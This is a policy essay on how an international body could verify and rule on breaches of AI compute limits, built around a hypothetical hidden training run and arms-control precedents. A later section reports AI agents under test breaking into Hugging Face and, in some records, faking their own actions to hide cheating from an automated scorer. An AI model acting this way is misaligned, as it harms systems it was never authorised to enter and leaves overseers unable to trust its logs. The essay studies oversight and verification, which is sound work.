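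If the three negotiate a treaty, they will have to decide whether two of them can outvote the third. Washington and Moscow never faced that question in their two-party commissions, and a third party with its own arsenal would not be neutral.

### Would a neutral member help?

The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) worked when both governments wanted to keep the agreement and the disputed activity was worth little to the side that had to stop it. It could then arrange a remedy as well as clear up a misunderstanding, but it could not make a finding against an unwilling party. In the Krasnoyarsk and 9M729 disputes, the accuser gathered the facts, ruled on the breach and chose the response, much as any state may when no court has jurisdiction.

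A neutral member with a casting vote could at least have produced a ruling. An early ruling on Krasnoyarsk might have helped Soviet officials who already thought the radar was a mistake, though Moscow's willingness to bargain until 1989 suggests that it would not have been enough. A ruling would probably have mattered more in the dispute over the 9M729 missile. Neutral engineers could have measured the missile without handing its design to a rival, and other governments could have drawn conclusions from a refusal to admit them. NATO's members accepted the American conclusion anyway, but countries outside the alliance had no independent finding to rely on.

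The two powers would probably have rejected a casting vote. A smaller change would be to let the joint commission keep handling routine questions in private, but allow either side to send a disputed fact to neutral experts after, say, 60 days. The experts would report what they found, or that the accused side had kept them out, and governments would decide whether there was a breach and how to respond. Moscow could still have refused to show the experts its missile, but a display it arranged itself would no longer have been the only alternative to American intelligence.

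## A suspected secret training run, judged under each design

Suppose a private AI company has secretly put 2,000 H100 chips into a disused aluminium smelter and run them for 12 days to train a new model, and one of its engineers tells a foreign embassy. The company's country has joined a treaty with the limits in MIRI's drafts. Its government has declared no data centre at the smelter and denies the story. At 2025 prices the chips would have cost about $60 million, which many companies could afford.

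Scher and colleagues estimate the speed of such a cluster by assuming that each H100 runs at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise number format that makes training faster. At that rate, one chip would need 11,691 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The smelter's chips ran for a total of 24,000 chip-days, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the treaty's limit.

### What the evidence would prove

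An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so the chips in the smelter would use 1.4 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but do not count on it for clusters of 1,000. A smelter is also a good hiding place because heavy power lines already lead to it, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit smelters. Even an exact meter reading could not distinguish training a new model from running an old one. Satellite pictures could not either, though they might show new cooling equipment on the roof.

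Chip registers are better at revealing missing chips. Under the US–China draft, each state lists the location, type and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips in its clusters, and updates the list every 90 days. If a dealer sold the company 2,000 chips that appear on no list, the company would have to account for them. But a register with no discrepancies proves little, because smuggled chips never enter it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, enough to fill the smelter more than twice, in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up.

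*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global chip register backed by a record of each chip's owners, identity checks on buyers, and later checks on the chips' locations. This would help track new chips but not those already lost. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025.

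Intercepted messages might show what the managers planned and, more importantly, whether the government knew. But the accuser decides how much of this material to share, as the United States did in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

The engineer is probably the best witness before anyone enters the site. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for every size of cluster the treaty covers, down to 16 chips. The engineer can say what the machines were doing, and inspectors could compare photographs of serial numbers with sales records. But the engineer may have seen only part of the project, or may be working for a rival government.

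Inspectors need access to the machines to count the operations. They could take the training code and two saved copies of the model from different points in the run, repeat the training from the first copy, and check whether the result matches the second. Without those files, they can only estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran, and the estimate depends heavily on assumptions. If the company used 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of top speed, the same 24,000 chip-days would come to about 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the limit.

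The accuser would therefore do better to allege a breach that is easier to prove than exceeding the 10²⁴ limit. Under the drafts, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s is a breach whatever the chips were doing, so finding one is enough. The drafts also require states to report in advance any training run above 10²² FLOP, a threshold that 2,000 chips pass in under an hour and a half. The IAEA Board similarly found that Syria had failed to declare a reactor, without having to prove that Syria wanted a bomb.

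### How sure a body should be

MIRI's drafts allow a challenge inspection on "credible information" and military action on "credible evidence". The two standards are worded almost identically, and the drafts set none for the ruling that should come between inspection and military action. The standard of proof should rise with the harm a mistake would do.

The engineer's account and a matching satellite picture should be enough to justify an inspection, since a mistake would mean only a few unpleasant days for an innocent company. A public finding of breach needs proof on at least the balance of probabilities, the standard Carlson recommends for the IAEA. An order to surrender chips could ruin a company, so it should require clear and convincing evidence, which American courts place between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ICJ requires "fully conclusive"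 evidence when one state accuses another of something exceptionally grave. Anyone who proposes to bomb a data centre should meet that test and also show that a dangerous run is under way or about to start, because destroying the smelter after the 12 days would not destroy copies of the model.

A high standard of proof would be unfair to the accuser if the accused could withhold the evidence. The ICJ faced this problem in its first case, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Britain could not prove who had laid them. In 1949 the judges held that when a state has exclusive control of the territory, its opponent may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, and they concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. An AI council could apply the same reasoning. Once inspectors have shown that an undeclared cluster existed, the state should have to show what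 ran on it, and the council could count missing logs against the state.

The US–China draft also covers cases in which nobody can prove whether a breach occurred. If the technical staff cannot get enough assurance that chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must verify that they stay off. This resembles the IAEA's power to act when it cannot verify compliance, but it has an immediate practical effect. But either council member can veto the staff's decisions, including this one.

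### Whether a ruling could come in time

The table compares how long clusters of different sizes need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with deadlines and delays from the drafts and existing bodies. The cluster times follow from the estimate by Scher and colleagues.

| H100 chips | Power for the chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Something that takes about as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | An elected member's term on the 15-seat AI council |
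| 26 | 18 kW | 15 months | The IAEA Board's delay between its finding on Iran in June 2025 and the referral in September 2026 |
| 130 | 91 kW | 90 days | The gap between updates of a state's chip register |
| 1,170 | 0.8 MW | 10 days | The time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for clarification |
| 2,000 | 1.4 MW | 6 days | Clarification (5 days) plus access (1 day) in the AI drafts |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | The 36 hours for acknowledging a complaint in the AI drafts |

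A company with 10,000 chips could finish the run before its government had to confirm receiving the complaint. An accuser can save time by skipping the questions and requesting an inspection immediately. But *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies still has the 15-seat council seek consensus for up to 24 hours before voting on a matter of substance, and the state then has 24 hours to open the site. About 5,800 chips could reach the limit in those two days. The US–China council has no deadline for deciding.

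Newer chips shorten these times further. Under the treaty, a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100s, so 5,000 of these faster chips would need the same 28 hours. The limit for further training of an existing model is ten times lower, so 1,000 H100s could also pass it in 28 hours.

A vote could therefore stop a run of this size only if somebody noticed the preparations, such as the purchase of the chips. A late ruling would still be useful, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they considered dangerous with 2025 training methods. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times the limit. If the company wanted to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, its 2,000 chips would need 19 months. A council that ruled within a few weeks of the first offence could prevent that larger run. The safety margin shrinks as training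 methods improve, so a council that takes a year to rule is relying on an old estimate of what is dangerous.

The finished model is harder to deal with than the chips because the company can copy it and run it somewhere else. MIRI's drafts let the council take away hardware and restrict "AI activities", which might include using the model, but they do not expressly let it demand the model's surrender or deletion. A treaty should include that power, although nobody could be certain that every copy was gone. The company could also wipe many disks in the 24 hours before inspectors enter, and guards at the gate would not notice. An order to stop the machines and preserve the logs should therefore take effect as soon as somebody requests an inspection.

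### The five designs

The table shows where the accused can block the case. "Great power" means the United States or China. The expert panel is modelled on the Kyoto Protocol's, with a penalty that the treaty fixes in advance.

| Design | Inspection | Ruling | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-type board | Either can refuse entry | Neither can block it alone | A great power can veto UN sanctions; a small state needs a permanent member's help |
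| OPCW-type inspection | Neither can lawfully refuse | Neither alone, but 14 of 41 council members can | As above for UN sanctions; neither can block the loss of its voting rights alone |
| 15-seat AI council | Neither has a veto, but either can reject inspectors | Neither can block it alone | A great power can ignore an order to give up chips |
| US–China council | A great power can block it | A great power can block it | A great power can block it |
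| Expert panel | Either can refuse entry, as the panel has no inspectors | Neither | Neither, except by leaving the treaty |

Suppose first that the smelter is in a small country with no council seat and no chip industry. An IAEA-type board would ask for access, and if the country refused twice, a simple majority could rule against it. This process might take months, and sanctions would then depend on the Security Council. OPCW-type inspectors could be inside within five days of giving notice, since blocking them would take 31 council votes, which the country would never get. A ruling against the country would need 28 votes, and the penalty might be no more than the loss of its own vote.

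The 15-seat council could hurt the country more, because it could order the country to hand over its chips, and other members could refuse to sell it new ones. The US–China council might act fastest, since only two governments need to agree. But if the country were a close partner of one of them, the two governments could bargain over the case in an unrelated negotiation, in which the country would have no say.

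The expert panel would give the country the fairest hearing but have the least evidence. Kyoto's reviewers worked mainly from national reports, and the country would leave the smelter out of its report. But if the engineer's documents were good enough, the penalty would follow without another vote. At Kyoto's rate of 1.3 to 1, the country would have to give up 2,600 chips for the 2,000 it had hidden, which could be most of the chips it owned.

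If the smelter were in Ohio or Inner Mongolia, the accused would be the United States or China. The fixed penalty would be trivial for either, because one large data centre can hold more than 100,000 chips, and either government could leave the treaty if it objected. An IAEA-type board could outvote either country on the finding, but either could keep inspectors out and veto sanctions. Under OPCW-type rules, either would probably fail to stop the inspection but could more easily block the ruling, because that takes 14 members opposing it or abstaining, including the accused if it has a seat.

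In the 15-seat council, Article X of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let the inspected state delay the inspection. That state must approve the inspectors, so a government that lost the vote could object to one name after another. States could prevent this by approving a long list in advance and giving up the right to object once a case begins. In the US–China council, the accused would not need to delay, because it has a veto.

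Scher and colleagues would reply that the main safeguard is each power's own verification, not the vote. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every monitored training run in writing. The two governments may interview each other's researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If Washington concluded that China was hiding a cluster, it could respond without the council's permission, and that prospect might deter Beijing.

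The reply has some force, since Washington and Moscow kept nuclear limits for decades on much the same basis. But the inspectors who approve training runs work at declared sites, and the smelter is undeclared. If the researchers there lied in their interviews, the Americans would have only satellites and informers to rely on. None of this would give other countries a ruling, so they would have to choose between an American accusation and a Chinese denial.

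Scher and colleagues also mention ways to make a consequence harder to block, though their draft does not include them. The two powers could put kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or build new chips that stop working unless several parties regularly renew their licences. The licences would expire automatically, without a council vote. But this would not affect chips smuggled years earlier, and a government might hesitate to run its hospitals or its army on machines that a rival could switch off.

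### When a state answers for a company

Governments have run most secret weapons programmes, but a secret AI training run could easily be the work of a company hiding it from its own government. The engineer's story alone does not show whether the state did anything wrong.

Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state is generally not responsible for a private company's conduct. It is responsible if the company exercises public powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Courts apply the control test strictly. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that the United States had armed, trained and financed the contras but was not responsible for their crimes because it had not controlled the operations in which they committed them. Under these rules, a subsidy or a defence contract would not make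 the smelter a state project, but an order from the defence ministry to train the model would.

A treaty can avoid most of this difficulty by giving the government duties of its own. In MIRI's drafts, a state must not train above the limit or "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The government is then responsible for failing to prevent the run, whoever carried it out. Lawyers usually judge such a failure by the standard of due diligence, the care that a responsible government would take with the powers and information it has.

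Under the word "permit", a government can still argue that it never permitted what it didn't know about. The US–China draft's rule on chip clusters is stricter, because each party "ensures" that they are in declared facilities. Even that may not be a guarantee, since in 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read a similar duty to ensure as requiring only the best possible efforts.

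Much would depend on how the chips reached the smelter and what officials did. If a licensed dealer sold the chips and no official asked where they went, the government was careless. If smugglers brought them in, and officials had checked heavy users of electricity but missed this one, the government probably did enough. If officials discovered the run and kept quiet, the state broke the US–China draft's rule that it must halt and report any run above the limits. A council could treat the first and last cases as breaches. In all three, it should be able to require the state to shut the cluster and secure the model, because this protects other countries whether or not anyone is at fault.

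AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may raise a further problem. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state should answer for the actions of the agents it deploys, under an updated reading of the Commission's articles. It leaves out agents that private companies deploy. If a company's agents started a forbidden run without an order from any employee, the duty not to permit the run would have to cover that case.

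### Pearce and the International Criminal Court

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, argues that arms control bodies are incomplete models because a cap on computing power would mostly bind companies and researchers. Pearce recommends studying the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences.

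The ICC's most useful principle for an AI treaty is complementarity, under which the court takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. In the smelter case, an international body would first ask whether the government had closed the site, secured the model and begun a serious investigation. If it had, the body could leave the company to national prosecutors. This would give an honest government a reason to report its own companies, and would replace the vague question of due diligence with specific steps that inspectors can check within weeks.

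Pearce also points to the ICC's detailed rules on cooperation. The company might be registered in one country, keep its chips in another and employ engineers in a third, so investigators would need help from all three. A company that breaks the rules in a lax country should not be able to profit from the resulting model elsewhere. That calls for some international oversight, because no national regulator can check what a company does in every country where it works.

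Pearce concedes that the ICC tries people rather than corporations, that the crimes it tries are far more obviously evil than an oversized training run, and that governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. The penalties Pearce has in mind are closer to those of the European Union's AI Act, where the maximum fine for banned systems is €35 million, or more for companies with a large enough worldwide turnover. Scher and colleagues go further, suggesting in a footnote that parties might explore treating the deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

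The ICC's record is less encouraging than its principles. The United States, China and Russia have not joined, and the court depends on governments to make its arrests. Mongolia, a member, hosted Vladimir Putin in 2024 and did not arrest him, despite the court's warrant. Complementarity also fails when the government is behind the crime, because it can run a sham investigation to keep the international body away. Pearce's argument is therefore much stronger for rogue companies in cooperative countries than for a great power's own project. The risk of prosecution might still matter there, since an engineer who could face trial abroad has one more reason to report the run.

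### Protecting secrets

Inspectors would have to examine a site that may hold a company's most valuable property, a trained model. The model is a file, so a dishonest inspector could steal the whole product, which is rarely possible at a chemical plant. The US–China draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a facility where they approve a training run, and lets staff examine the training data only under supervision, with a record of who saw what. The same rules would suit a challenge inspection. Inspectors could repeat part of the run on the site's own machines and leave with only the number of operations and a note on how they calculated it.

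Under that draft, inspectors may tell the council only what bears on the treaty, yet the technical staff must pass everything they receive or produce to the American and Chinese governments. A company in India or France might reasonably fear that an inspection would help its competitors. For sensitive sites such as military data centres, the draft allows more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. Governments may refuse to sign without this exception, but one planning a secret run would naturally choose such a site.

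Secrecy can also make a hearing unfair. The accused state needs to know the evidence to answer it, but the engineer may be in danger if the state works out who talked. A small group of independent lawyers could see the full file, question the engineer in private and give the state a summary. No finding should rest on an anonymous witness alone. In the smelter case it would not have to, because an inspection could show whether the chips are there.

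### How outsiders investigated OpenAI

A 2026 investigation shows how such fact-finding works when the company controls access. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let in two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators spent six days at the company over three visits and published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended.

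That is fast by the standards of the treaty bodies. The investigators received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and a copy of the message board on which the agents had coordinated. To check whether OpenAI had given them everything, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, but because the records had gaps, they held only a little over 90 per cent of that activity. Treaty inspectors could test a government's files in the same way.

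But the investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. The company set the dates under study, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not search the company's computers directly or run the main model involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the company cut nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording.

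The evidence was not fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had faked some of their own actions, mostly in small tests, to hide cheating from the automatic scorer. An inspector at the smelter could not take computer logs at face value either. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, using an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found no deliberate falsehoods in that model's analysis but could not rule them out. A treaty inspectorate should have its own analysis systems rather than borrow them from the accused.

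In late July, just before its staff began work at OpenAI, METR set out what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, complete records, staff interviews and searches of the training data. A reader commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American crash investigators have, required by law if companies will not grant it voluntarily. The comparison fits because an airline cannot choose which parts of the wreckage investigators see. A national law of this kind would also give treaty inspectors a competent local partner when they investigated a company, but not when they investigated the government itself.

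### Do nuclear analogies fail?

Some critics think the search for an AI version of the IAEA is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology matters to world politics mainly because of the bomb. Second, AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few suppliers can keep from everyone else. Chips get smuggled, rival manufacturers catch up, and software can be copied without limit. Third, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. The article argues instead for bodies that set standards for widely used technology, such as ICAO.

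The objection that AI has general uses is the easiest to answer. Chlorine is also widely used, yet chemical weapons inspectors have been able to establish when someone used it to attack a town. ICAO's example supports giving some body the power to rule on breaches, since its council judges disputes between states as well as overseeing standards. Gomes wants to keep openly available models legal, but expects that AI will need an institution "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA. An AI treaty can borrow the division of work between inspectors and a council without treating every model like a nuclear weapon.

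The lack of an equivalent to uranium is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues argue that advanced chips come close, because frontier training needs thousands of them. In 2025, TSMC made around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML alone made the machines for printing them. The argument weakens as China builds its own supply chain and as training needs fewer chips. If anyone could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on ordinary office computers, no council could tell who had broken the treaty, whatever its voting rules.

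One objection to a computing limit is that AI improves by degrees, so a ruling that a training run broke the limit may not mean the model is unusually dangerous. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁴, yet only the first breaks the rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues defend a computing limit as an indirect but measurable proxy for risk, and want experts to revise it regularly by testing what models of a given size can do. The limit also misses some dangerous work. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

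Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and courts enforce them easily because the penalty depends on how far over the limit the driver went. A council could require only correction when a run at a declared site goes 10 per cent over the limit, and keep its harshest measures for a hidden cluster like the one in the smelter, where concealment is better evidence of danger than the number of operations.
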